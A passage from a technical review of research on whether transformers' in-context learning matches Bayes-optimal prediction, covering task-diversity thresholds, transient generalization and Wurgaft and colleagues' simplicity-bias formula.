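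Feder and Urbanke compared these networks with a rule that gives each token a probability proportional to its count so far plus one half. On short sequences from related rows, this counting rule did about as well as the Bayesian predictor. At depth 8 and 64 tokens, its loss was 0.211 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's, while the transformer's was 0.012 bits higher. On unrelated rows of depth 1, the counting rule did 0.337 bits worse than a uniform forecast. The networks were therefore not just counting tokens. But the counting rule is the Bayesian forecast for independent draws under a particular prior, so the test excludes a simpler family of sources without ruling out every non-Bayesian heuristic.

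The last test concerns copying. When a token comes up again, a predictor can raise the probability of whatever followed it before. At depth 0, where all rows of a related-rows source are identical, copying only adds noise. At greater depths it should start to help once the sequence is long enough. Feder and Urbanke trained pairs of four-layer networks on the same sequences, but shuffled the tokens after the first one for one network in each pair. At depth 3 and 64 tokens, the network trained on ordered sequences had a loss 0.263 bits lower than its pair when both were tested on ordered sequences. Token order lowered the Bayesian predictor's loss by 0.262 bits. The standard errors were nearly 0.03.

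At depth 0, using the order increased the loss for both, as the ideal predicts. After 32 tokens, however, the increase was about twice as large for the transformers (0.061 to 0.067 bits) as for the Bayesian predictor (0.031 bits).

### Why a transformer can imitate the ideal

Feder and Urbanke explain these results by splitting the Bayesian forecast into two steps,

$$p(b\mid x_{1:t})=F\big(S(x_{1:t})\big)_b .$$

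S reduces the sequence to sufficient statistics, the quantities that contain everything relevant to the forecast. F turns those quantities into probabilities. For a coin, S consists of the number of heads h and the number of flips n, whatever the prior. F depends on the prior. For uniformly distributed biases it is (h + 1)/(n + 2), and for biases of 0.2 or 0.8 it is

$$0.2+\frac{0.6}{1+4^{\,n-2h}}.$$

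A transformer has suitable parts for both steps. Its attention layers can count by selecting the relevant tokens from earlier positions and averaging over them, and its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, can learn F. Hidden pairs need more stages, because the network has to count each label's successors, compare labels to find which ones share a symbol, and then make a forecast. Feder and Urbanke suggest that this is why two layers were not enough. They did not examine the networks' internal activity, and they say that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior. A network that learned S and F directly would pass all four tests without representing a distribution over latent tasks.

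The account also implies that F should be unreliable for counts that never occur in training, and one of the coin experiments supports this. A network trained only on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 received 128 flips at 0.2 followed by 128 at 0.8. Each head multiplies the exact odds favoring 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. The first 128 flips contain about 77 more tails than heads, so the Bayesian forecast should not switch until around flip 256. By flip 228 the sequence has about 106 heads, a count that the training coins almost never produce. At that point the transformer's loss was 0.174 bits lower than the Bayesian predictor's, but by flip 256 it was about 0.03 bits higher, which suggests that its forecast shifted more gradually. A network trained on uniformly distributed biases, for which such counts are ordinary, stayed within 0.009 bits of the exact value throughout.

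Separate mechanisms can also produce what looks like a single Bayesian skill. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on interleaved segments of several time series. Each series followed its own hidden linear rule, and a label at the start of every segment identified the series. When an earlier series resumes, the network needs the label to predict the first value, but that value is then enough to identify the series. The network learned to predict the second value much earlier in training than the first, and pruning its internal connections to find the essential ones revealed distinct circuits for the two predictions. A Bayesian predictor would use the label and the observed values together from the start. It describes the network's behavior at the end of training, but not the order in which the network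 learned the two predictions or its use of separate circuits for them.

### Mixtures of function classes

The evidence so far concerns discrete tokens. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, tested regression problems in which the type of function is also uncertain. For two function classes, the Bayesian prediction for a prompt P is

$$M(P)=\beta_1(P)\,M_1(P)+\beta_2(P)\,M_2(P),$$

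where M₁ and M₂ are the best predictions for each class alone, and the weights β₁ and β₂ are the posterior probabilities of the classes.

In their cleanest experiment, every function was a weighted sum of ten inputs. The weight on the first input was 3 in one class and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine weights came from a standard Gaussian. This setup can distinguish averaging over the classes from picking one class and then solving the problem. Before any examples, the Bayesian predictor averages the two classes and predicts zero, with an expected squared error of 18. Picking a class at random gives an expected error of 9 when the guess is right and 45 when it is wrong, or 27 on average. As examples accumulate, the class becomes clear and the two strategies' predictions converge.

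Panwar and colleagues found that a 12-layer transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of the Bayesian mixture across prompt lengths. They also solved for the ten weights implied by the network's predictions, and these were nearly identical to the Bayesian weights. They conclude that a transformer does not need to recognize the task before solving it. The results are evidence against an early all-or-nothing choice, but a network could still compute the class probabilities in one layer and the prediction in a later one.

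Panwar and colleagues also retrained the transformer with different priors, which tests more directly whether the Bayes-optimal predictor explains a behavior. They used functions built from waves of different frequencies. When the training data represented all frequencies equally, the transformer's predictions favored no particular frequency if several functions fitted the prompt. When low frequencies dominated the training data, its predictions favored low frequencies. The preference for smooth functions here came from the data rather than from the simplicity bias of neural networks.

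### The same objective with different results

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* reports some of the closest numerical matches between transformers and the Bayes-optimal predictor. In one of its tasks, each sequence reveals a new random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The Bayesian forecast for a new input is uniform over the outputs that have not appeared yet. In another, the opening tokens describe a hidden Markov model with five states, and the network must keep updating the probability of each state. The entropy of the transformers' forecasts differed from the exact Bayesian value by an average of 0.003 bits on the matching task and 0.000075 bits on the hidden Markov task. The KL divergence, which compares the full forecasts, was about 0.0008 nats for new inputs on the matching task and 0.0001 nats on the hidden Markov task.

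The matching task is not a strong test of posterior computation, because a network that never repeats an output and gives the others equal probability would also be exact. The hidden Markov task is harder to pass with a shortcut. On sequences two and a half times as long as those in training, the network's error rose to only 0.029 bits.

They also trained feed-forward networks with almost the same number of weights as the transformers but no attention or recurrence. These networks received the entire context as input and trained on the same objective, so the Bayes-optimal predictor was also the same. Their entropy errors were 1.85 bits on the matching task and about 0.4 bits on the hidden Markov task. Neither the objective nor the Bayes-optimal predictor can therefore explain why the transformers succeeded and the feed-forward networks failed.

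Models without attention also achieved low errors, so attention alone does not explain the results. On the matching task, an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had an error of 0.009 bits, close to the comparison transformer's 0.007. The LSTM failed on the hidden Markov task, with an error of 0.411 bits. But Mamba, another architecture without attention, reached 0.024 bits on that task and beat the comparison transformer's 0.049. That transformer was nearly the same size as the one that achieved 0.000075 bits, so differences in setup within one architecture changed the error about 650-fold. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* presents the ranking as what each architecture achieved under its training protocol, not as a limit on what it could achieve.

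Transformers can also fail to match the Bayes-optimal predictor. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) trained transformers on matchings among 16 symbols. Half of the sequences used a shift, which adds the same hidden number to every input and wraps around at 16, and the other half used an arbitrary one-to-one matching. After three pairs that fit a shift, the posterior probability of a shift is 99.5%. When the tokens were ordinary numbers, a transformer with 2.8 million weights had an average entropy error of 0.12 bits, and one with 25 million weights had an average error of 0.008 bits.

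Dalal and colleagues then gave every sequence its own random relabeling of the numbers, with a key at the start. This makes no difference to the Bayes-optimal predictor, since the key contains all the missing information. The transformer's error rose to 1.28 bits. A network with 316 million weights still had an error of 1.17 bits, and training a 25-million-weight network more than three times as long did not improve it. When every sequence used the same relabeling, the error was only 0.009 bits, so unfamiliar symbols did not cause the larger error. Networks also learned to translate symbols perfectly with the key when that was the whole task. When they had to both translate and add the hidden number, their accuracy was 18.6%, compared with about 6% for guessing.

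A second failure is harder to interpret. With ordinary numbers as tokens, transformers did not learn to detect functions of the form ax + b (with wraparound at 17), and the error stayed at about 1.1 bits even with nine times as many weights. But Dalal and colleagues did not try longer training or an easier starting curriculum on this task. The ax + b networks may have needed more time, since without a curriculum their network made no progress on shifts for 80,000 steps before abruptly learning them.

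These failures show that the training objective alone cannot explain a network's behavior. The objective determines the optimal predictor, but whether a network learns it also depends on the architecture, how the data represent the problem, and the course of training. A defender of the Bayesian explanation can reply that its predictions were always meant only for networks that learn their task well. That is reasonable if there is evidence, separate from the behavior being explained, that the network has learned the task. Feder and Urbanke have such evidence because they measured gaps on ordinary sequences as well as responses to scrambled labels and unseen tokens.

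Panwar and colleagues set a looser condition. They attribute Bayesian behavior to "high-capacity" transformers, meaning that some sufficiently large model behaves this way. A particular network's failure can't refute that claim, since a larger one might succeed. The relabeled shifts give reason not to rely on this condition, because a 112-fold increase in model size barely changed the error. Predicting that failure would have required knowing which computations a transformer can learn through training. The Bayes-optimal predictor doesn't provide that information, because it is the same for every architecture.

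## Experiments in which the departure from Bayes produces the behavior

Dalal and colleagues' networks did worse at their task because they missed the Bayes-optimal predictor, but departing from that predictor can also make a network more capable. When the training data contain a limited set of tasks, the Bayes-optimal predictor memorizes those tasks and handles new ones badly. Some transformers trained on such data nevertheless solve new tasks almost optimally.

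### Regression with a fixed set of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) reported the founding result in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each latent task is a vector w of eight coefficients. An example pairs a random input x with the output w·x plus noise of variance 0.25, and a sequence contains up to 16 examples. Before training, they drew M vectors from a standard Gaussian and kept them fixed. Every training sequence used one of these vectors with fresh inputs and noise. They trained an eight-layer transformer on about 128 million sequences using squared-error loss.

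Two Bayesian predictors serve as references. Each estimates the task vector from the examples so far and applies the estimate to the new input. The memorizing predictor averages the M training vectors, weighting each by its likelihood:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_i\,w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_i},\qquad \ell_i=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big).$$

The generalizing predictor has the Gaussian itself as its prior. Its estimate is ridge regression, a least-squares fit pulled slightly toward zero:

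$$\hat w_{\text{gen}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where the rows of X are the inputs, y lists the outputs and σ² is the noise variance. Neither formula has a parameter that a researcher could tune to fit the transformer.

An example with one coefficient shows how the memorizing predictor and ridge regression differ. Suppose the only training tasks are slopes of 1 and −1. If the first example has input 1 and output 1, the memorizing predictor estimates a slope of 0.999 and ridge regression only 0.8, so the memorizing predictor does better on this training task. Now suppose the true slope is 2 and the first example has input 1 and output 2. Ridge regression estimates 1.6, and after ten such examples 1.95. The memorizing predictor estimates 1.0 after both one example and ten, because 1 is the closest slope in its prior.

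### The task diversity threshold

With up to about 64 training vectors, the transformer's error closely tracked the memorizing predictor's, low on the training tasks and high on new ones. With more vectors, its error on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression, much faster than the memorizing predictor's did. Its error on the training tasks was then higher than the memorizing predictor's, so it had not fully minimized its training loss.

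Raventós and colleagues then gave the networks more sequences without adding vectors. More data about the same tasks should push a network toward the memorizing predictor, and it did with 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ vectors. From 2¹⁵ (32,768) vectors upward, the extra data instead brought the network closer to ridge regression, on both new and old tasks. They call the crossover, between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵, the task diversity threshold.

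The memorizing predictor also converges to ridge regression as M grows, which could make the result trivial. Raventós and colleagues tested this by raising the number of coefficients. Each time that number doubled, the threshold only about doubled too, from roughly 2¹⁴ vectors for 8 coefficients to 2¹⁶ for 32. With 2²⁰ vectors, adding coefficients moved the memorizing predictor further from ridge regression, while the transformer stayed about as close to ridge regression as before. The transformers therefore matched ridge regression with far fewer vectors than the memorizing predictor needed.

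They also tested new vectors lying between two training vectors. With 2⁵ training vectors, the transformer did no better than the memorizing predictor at the midpoint, and with 2¹⁵ it matched ridge regression there. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports a similar pattern without noise, where the memorizing predictor picks the training vector that fits best. Transformers performed about as well as that predictor with few training tasks and better with many.

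### Which prior, and what selects it

The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training data fails on new vectors, so it cannot explain why the networks above the threshold succeed on them. Networks that approximated it more closely would do worse on those vectors. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference on the training distribution cannot fully explain in-context learning.

A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that ridge regression is also exact Bayesian inference, only with a different prior. That prior is the Gaussian from which the training vectors were drawn, so it was not chosen merely to fit the behavior. The networks also seem to learn the shape of this wider distribution. Raventós and colleagues repeated the experiment with coefficients drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and found a threshold in the same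 range. Above it, networks approached the performance of a network trained on unlimited Laplace tasks.

The reply correctly describes the form of the forecasts but does not explain why the network uses the wider prior. For any finite M, the memorizing predictor has the lower expected training loss, so something other than the loss must lead the network to the predictor with the wider prior.

Simple imprecision in memory is not enough to explain how well the transformer does on new tasks. A network that stored each training vector only roughly might act as if the vector were a small cloud of possible vectors, and the clouds would cover some new tasks. Raventós and colleagues built this predictor and gave the clouds whatever width worked best on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more training vectors, the transformer still beat it.

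Too little training could also explain the threshold. Raventós and colleagues tested this by training a smaller, four-layer network for four times as long, and its threshold stayed at about 2^11.5 vectors. With up to 2^10 vectors, the network approached ridge regression and then moved away, and the time of closest approach grew roughly as the square root of the number of vectors. With more vectors, the network kept approaching ridge regression until training ended, past the point where that trend predicts it would turn away. Raventós and colleagues take this break as a sign that networks above the threshold learn differently, not just more slowly. They acknowledge that training was finite and that the learning rate decayed, which limits how far the weights can move late in a run. Wurgaft and colleagues, who fit these transitions with a weighted mixture of the two predictors, dispute the conclusion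 about longer training.

Changing the network or its training did move the threshold. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, lowered it, although networks above the threshold then matched ridge regression less closely. Adding layers or widening the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token, raised the threshold in the small network, but widening the embeddings in the eight-layer network had no effect. None of these changes alters either Bayesian predictor, so the threshold must depend on the network and its training as well as on the tasks.

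### Generalizing first and memorizing later

A network can also show both kinds of behavior in one training run. Panwar and colleagues noticed that some networks solve new regression tasks early in training and later lose the ability. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using two-layer transformers, again with eight coefficients and 16 examples but half the noise variance.

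| Number of training vectors | Course of training |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Approaches ridge regression, then moves to the memorizing predictor |
| 182 and 256 | Approaches ridge regression, then moves partway back |
| 362 or more | Approaches ridge regression and stays there |

With 128 vectors, error on new tasks was lowest after about 15,000 of the 150,000 training steps. After that, the network moved closer to the Bayes-optimal predictor for its training data and got worse at new tasks. This is the most direct evidence that the departure from Bayes produces the ability to solve new tasks, because the ability disappears as the departure shrinks within a single run. Aswadi and colleagues found the same sequence in the posteriors implied by their networks' rollouts. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training loss fell steadily regardless of the number of tasks,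 but test loss rose during training when there were few tasks and fell when there were many.

Carroll and colleagues explain the sequence as a changing tradeoff between accuracy and complexity. They borrow a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. In Bayesian inference over a network's weights, the preferred solution after n training samples is approximately the one with the smallest value of

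$$nL+\lambda\log n,$$

where L is the solution's average loss and λ is its complexity, a kind of effective number of parameters. The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple but less accurate solution wins at first and a complex but more accurate one wins later.

If the memorizing solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a complexity higher by 20, the preference switches to it after about 20,000 samples. If its loss is lower by only 0.001, the switch comes after about 250,000. Adding training tasks shrinks the difference in loss and should increase the complexity of memorizing, and both changes delay the switch.

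Carroll and colleagues' estimates of λ for the trained networks partly support this. In the networks that memorized, λ rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge-like networks at about the point where transient generalization began. But λ stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, possibly because the networks only partly matched the memorizing predictor. The theory describes Bayesian inference over weights, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through them, so applying the theory to training is an analogy.

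The theory fails most clearly in implying that every network should eventually move away from ridge regression, since those trained on 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues list four possible reasons without settling on one: limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

### How much data memorizing requires

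*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) calculates when each predictor should appear. The task has D topics, each a random distribution over K kinds of token, and every training document contains T tokens drawn from one topic. The generalizing predictor is the add-one rule, which estimates a token's probability after t tokens as (count + 1)/(t + K), where count is the number of times that token has appeared so far. The memorizing predictor requires the distributions of all D topics.

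A learner that makes the best possible use of N documents, but has to infer the topics from them, has an average excess loss over the memorizing predictor of about

$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT},$$

or half the number of unknown parameters divided by the number of training tokens. With 512 topics, 32 kinds of token and 12,800 documents of 128 tokens each, the excess is about 0.005 nats. Twice as many topics would require twice as many documents for the same accuracy. The amount of data needed to learn the add-one rule, by contrast, does not depend on the number of topics. With enough topics, the generalizing predictor therefore appears first, and the range of dataset sizes over which it lasts widens as topics are added.

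One-layer transformers followed both predictions, which used no fitted parameters. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that generalization to new topics must eventually disappear as the training set grows, unless regularization or a limit on network size or training prevents it. They object to calling this predictor "memorizing" and prefer "specialised", because it stores the topics, not the documents, and predicts new documents from those topics well.

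In their experiments, the departure from the memorizing predictor is largely estimation error, but that explanation fits the networks of Raventós and colleagues poorly. The 32,768 vectors used to train those networks contain about 262,000 coefficients, and training supplied about 2 billion examples, or nearly 8,000 per coefficient. The comparison is rough because regression is a different problem and gradient descent may use data inefficiently. Still, with so many examples, limited capacity or incomplete optimization is a more likely cause than a shortage of data.

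### Four predictors for Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, separate two of these causes by experiment. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains with ten possible tokens. Chains allow a second choice besides the prior, because a predictor can use only the frequency of each token or also the transitions between neighboring tokens. The two choices give four predictors:

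| Prior | Uses token frequencies | Uses transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Training chains only | Identifies the chain from how often each token occurs | Identifies the chain from its transitions |
| All possible chains | (count of the token + 1)/(tokens so far + 10) | (count of the transition + 1)/(visits to the current token + 10) |

Only the top-right predictor is Bayes-optimal for the training data. The two in the left column apply Bayes' rule to a likelihood that ignores token order.

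Across the numbers of chains and stages of training examined, the transformer's forecasts almost always approximated one of the four Bayesian predictors. Every network began by using token frequencies under the wide prior. With few chains, it moved to identifying the chain, first from frequencies and then gradually from transitions. With many chains, it switched abruptly to counting transitions under the wide prior. With an intermediate number, it counted transitions for a while and then memorized the chains. The predictors describe these stages well, but choosing among them after seeing the behavior doesn't explain why the stages come in that order.

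Gibson and colleagues also looked inside the network and found something close to a posterior only in the memorizing stages. In those stages, the second attention layer averages information about pairs of tokens into a single vector. When they replaced this vector with one from a sequence generated by another chain, the network predicted according to the other chain's transitions. The vector also encoded the posterior over training chains better than the transition counts. In the generalizing stage that uses transitions, the network relies on an induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and averages what followed them. This produces nearly the Bayesian forecast, but the network does not appear to represent a distribution over chains.

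One of the two thresholds that separate the outcomes is at about 94 chains. Below it, the network memorizes without first learning to count transitions. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race between two circuits, in which the first to predict well reduces the other's training signal. Near the threshold, networks trained from different random seeds either formed the induction head early or did not form it within 50,000 steps.

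To test whether learning speed helps select the prior, they used only a tenth of the normal gradient to train the first layer to attend to the previous token, and lengthened training to compensate. The threshold roughly doubled. The data, loss, architecture and all four Bayesian predictors stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that learning speed does help select the prior. In a second test, they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain had generated each sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold. This result is harder to interpret because the extra input also changes what an optimal predictor would do.

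The second threshold depends on capacity. Between the two thresholds, networks generalize first and then memorize, and the delay grows steeply with the number of chains. Extrapolating the delay suggests that memorization stops at about 7,000 chains, and extrapolating the share of chains that networks memorize gives about 5,000. The figure of 7,000 is uncertain because a network that has not memorized by the end of a run might still do so later. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, removing one of the two hidden layers that turn the averaged vector into a forecast lowered the threshold about tenfold. Similarly, Raventós and colleagues' small network had a higher threshold when it had more layers or wider embeddings.

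## Explaining the departure as optimal under limited resources

Gibson and colleagues changed which predictor a network learned by slowing learning in one layer, without changing the training data or the loss. A full explanation has to include how limits like this select a prior, and Wurgaft and colleagues propose a formula for this. They treat training as a second level of Bayesian inference, in which the hypotheses are the memorizing and generalizing predictors and the learner starts with a bias toward simple ones. A network that generalizes when memorizing would lower its loss can then still count as Bayesian, because its bias is part of the prior.

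### Training as a choice between two predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on three kinds of task. In the urn task, each sequence is a series of draws from one of D urns, each with its own proportions of 8, 12 or 16 types of ball. The second task is linear regression with a fixed set of coefficient vectors, like that of Raventós and colleagues. The third is classification. Each prompt lists noisy items labeled 0 or 1 and ends with a fresh noisy copy of one of them, which the network has to label. The network can find the matching item in the prompt, which also works for new items, or recall the label from training.

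For each setup they trained 11 networks, on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, usually for 100,000 steps. They model the forecast of a network after N steps as a weighted average of the memorizing forecast M and the generalizing forecast G:

$$h = w\,M+(1-w)\,G,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

Here η is the log odds of M over G given the training data. By Bayes' rule, it is the sum of two terms, one for how much better M predicts the training data and one for how plausible M was before training:

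$$\eta=\log\frac{P(\text{data}\mid M)}{P(\text{data}\mid G)}+\log\frac{P(M)}{P(G)}.$$

### From two assumptions to the odds

The first assumption is that a network's loss falls as a power of the amount of training, L(N) ≈ L(∞) + A/N^α. An ideal Bayesian learner would use every training sequence fully. If M's average loss is lower than G's by ΔL, then N sequences would add N·ΔL to the log odds. Networks learn less efficiently, so Wurgaft and colleagues replace N with a smaller effective number of samples. They add up A/n^α over the N steps and divide by the predictor's average loss L, which gives

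$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}\approx\gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

with γ collecting the constants. If α is 0.5, four times as much training supplies only twice as much evidence.

This step is looser than the rest of the derivation. They describe the sum as the loss that training has removed, but A/n^α is the loss left to remove at step n. The loss removed by step N is A(1 − N^(−α)), which levels off. The average loss L also differs between the two predictors and changes with the number of tasks, yet γ is a single constant. N^(1−α) is safer to read as an assumption that evidence builds up with diminishing returns.

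The second assumption is simplicity bias. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A standard result in algorithmic information theory links this length to a prior probability of 2^(−K). Wurgaft and colleagues use 2^(−K^β) instead, where the exponent β allows for the difference between writing a program and implementing it in a transformer.

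Putting the two assumptions together gives

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

As in the tradeoff that Carroll and colleagues propose, early in training the complexity term usually favors generalizing, but later the loss advantage of memorizing can outweigh it. Here the complexity term stays constant as training continues.

No program can compute K exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it by file compression. They compress the Python code for each predictor, along with any data it needs, using each of four standard programs, and keep the smallest result. The memorizing predictor needs a table of all the training tasks, so its file grows as tasks are added. The researchers compute ΔL from the two ideal predictors. Neither K nor ΔL depends on the trained network, so only α, β and γ have to be fitted.

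### One set of odds, worked through

In an invented example, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and γ = 1. The memorizing predictor M has a loss 0.02 nats lower than G's, and the compressed files take 20,000 bits for M and 5,000 for G. The complexity penalty is then 0.693 × (11.89 − 8.41), or 2.41. After some series of draws, G gives a red ball a probability of 0.6 and M gives it 0.8.

| Training steps | Loss term | Log odds of M | Weight on M | Forecast for red |
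|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1.00 | −1.41 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | −0.41 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 40,000 | 4.00 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 100,000 | 6.32 | 3.91 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The weights are equal when η is zero, which happens at

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

or about 14,600 steps here.

If the number of urns doubles, and the table of urns took up 15,000 of M's 20,000 bits, the file grows to 35,000 bits and the penalty to 3.65. More urns also bring the two predictors closer together. If this halves the loss advantage to 0.01, the crossover moves to about 133,000 steps, nine times as late. A researcher who stops at 100,000 steps would find a weight of only 0.38 on the memorizing predictor and might conclude that the network had passed a task diversity threshold. The same formula thus gives both the threshold and transient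 generalization.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three parameters jointly to the forecasts of all 11 networks in a setup, using 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity and holding out the rest. They repeated the fit for 72 such maps, varying the prompt length, the task dimension and the width of the feed-forward layers.

| Task | Match between predicted and actual forecasts (mean) | Correlation of the weight on M with relative distance |
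|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | Rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The middle column is weaker evidence than it looks, because M and G often make similar forecasts on a prompt from a training task, so a formula with the wrong weights could still match the network fairly well. The right-hand column tests the weights themselves against the relative distance between the two predictors, which the formula was not fitted to. But across much of each map, far from the boundary, the weight is close to 0 or 1, so a high correlation mainly shows that the formula puts the boundary in the right place.

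Placing that boundary with three parameters is still an achievement. An earlier method fits a separate weight for every combination of training time and task diversity, which takes over 900 parameters per map and cannot predict combinations it was not fitted to. However, the held-out combinations used to test the three-parameter formula come from the same grid as the fitted ones, so they test whether it can interpolate between fitted combinations, which is easier than predicting the results of much longer training.

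### Predictions about longer training

One prediction is that the relative distance should follow an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against N^(1−α), and the measured curves have this shape. Another is that behavior should change fastest near the boundary. Wurgaft and colleagues checked this using second derivatives of the logistic curves they had already fitted. This check adds little, because any logistic curve bends most on either side of its midpoint.

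The most informative prediction is that N*, the time at which a network becomes closer to the memorizing predictor, should grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks, because adding tasks raises the complexity penalty and shrinks the loss advantage. To test this in the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues extended training to 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512, with a decaying learning rate. N* did grow faster than linearly with the number of urns, but the last two measured points deviated from the predicted curve because the networks' progress toward memorization had slowed.

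Other long runs depart from the formula more seriously. Under the formula, M's weight should eventually reach 1 whenever M has the lower loss. With a constant learning rate, the measured curves leveled off early, most clearly for 256 urns. Decaying the learning rate brought some networks closer to the predicted path, but others leveled off again when training continued. In regression, decay worked when the learning rate warmed up over 500 steps but largely failed when it warmed up over 5,000, even though the data, architecture and both ideal predictors were the same. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions do not account for this early leveling off.

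Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the task diversity threshold, longer training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues say this claim is refuted. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to ridge regression during training, but they approached the memorizing predictor faster, so the relative distance kept shifting toward memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues expect every such network to turn away from ridge regression eventually, though perhaps only after very long training.

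The first part of the argument is sound, because a network can approach both predictors at once, and measuring only its distance from ridge regression would not reveal the shift. The second part is an extrapolation. The networks had not yet moved away from ridge regression, and the curves that leveled off early show that a shift toward memorizing can stop partway. The runs also used far fewer tasks than the 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ at which Raventós and colleagues found the threshold in their larger network.

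Gibson and colleagues give a reason to expect a permanent threshold. In their Markov chain networks, the delay between generalizing and memorizing grew roughly as the inverse square of the distance to a critical number of chains, so it would become infinite at that number. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, however, N* becomes infinite only if the memorizing predictor's loss advantage vanishes, and that predictor keeps some advantage for any finite number of tasks. The runs so far are too short to decide between the two accounts.

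Cagnetta and Christensen studied the same urn task and found a simpler relation, in which the data needed for memorizing grows in proportion to the number of urns. The two results may be compatible, because Cagnetta and Christensen varied the number of training documents and tuned the training for each, while Wurgaft and colleagues counted steps of a fixed procedure. If the evidence accumulated after N steps grows as N^(1−α) and α is 0.5, a data requirement proportional to the number of urns translates into a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of urns.

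### How much the assumed limits explain

Wurgaft and colleagues removed the parameters one at a time to see which ones matter. Without α, so that each training sequence counts fully, the formula predicts that networks memorize much too early. Without β, it penalizes complexity far too sharply. So an ideal Bayesian learner with the standard simplicity prior does not behave like these networks. The formula's fit depends on both adjustments for the limits of real training and on their fitted sizes.

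The complexity estimate is also flawed. It uses compressed code size, which measures how hard a predictor is to write in Python, not counting the standard software library, and some operations in that library may be much harder for a transformer than others. This caused a failure in classification with 16-dimensional items. The networks memorized when there were few items, but the formula gave memorizing too little weight because the two compressed programs were about the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the generalizing predictor's code size by five in the three setups with 16-dimensional items, which improved the fit but did not fully repair it.

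That factor of five is a fourth parameter, chosen after seeing the behavior. Carroll and colleagues provide some independent support for it, since they estimated lower complexity for regression networks that had memorized a few tasks than for those that approximated ridge regression. But their measure applies only to trained networks, so it cannot be used to estimate an ideal predictor's complexity in advance. Compression can, but it ignores the architecture. Wurgaft and colleagues name an architecture-dependent measure as the main improvement their account needs.

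Network width raises a similar issue. Wider feed-forward layers made networks memorize more, and the formula captured this once β was refitted for each width. The fitted β fell exponentially as width increased, which Wurgaft and colleagues interpret as a weaker penalty on complexity in larger networks. This is plausible, but β was estimated from the behavior it is supposed to explain. The refits show that the formula can describe the effect of width, but it can predict behavior at a new width only if the trend in β holds there too.

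Cagnetta and Christensen call this framework phenomenological, meaning that it describes the pattern without deriving it. For the urn task, they replace both assumptions with a parameter count. Up to rescaling, the add-one rule is a linear map from the counts of K kinds of token to K forecast probabilities, and such a map has K² parameters. The memorizing predictor has K − 1 parameters for each of D topics. With 32 kinds of token and 512 topics, the linear map has 1,024 parameters and the memorizing predictor has 15,872, so a learner needs far less data to learn the generalizing predictor. This derives the simplicity bias from the data instead of assuming it, but they do not prove that the argument about the linear map applies to a trained transformer.

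The formula also does not establish whether the networks are bounded-optimal. A different learning-rate schedule moved some networks closer to the memorizing predictor, which has the lower training loss. This suggests that the original networks were not the best available for their architecture and number of steps. Wurgaft and colleagues do show that the networks behave much like a Bayesian learner with a particular prior and a particular inefficiency.

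### How much the Bayesian part explains

The Bayesian part of the account supplies M and G, which have no adjustable parameters and specify the forecast for every prompt. It also restricts how the weight can depend on the number of tasks, because ΔL and K are calculated before anyone looks at the network. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the formula with reduced versions of itself. A more demanding comparison would use a rival with three parameters and no Bayesian derivation, such as a logistic curve in the logarithms of training time and task diversity. If that rival fitted equally well, the formula's success would be due mostly to M and G.

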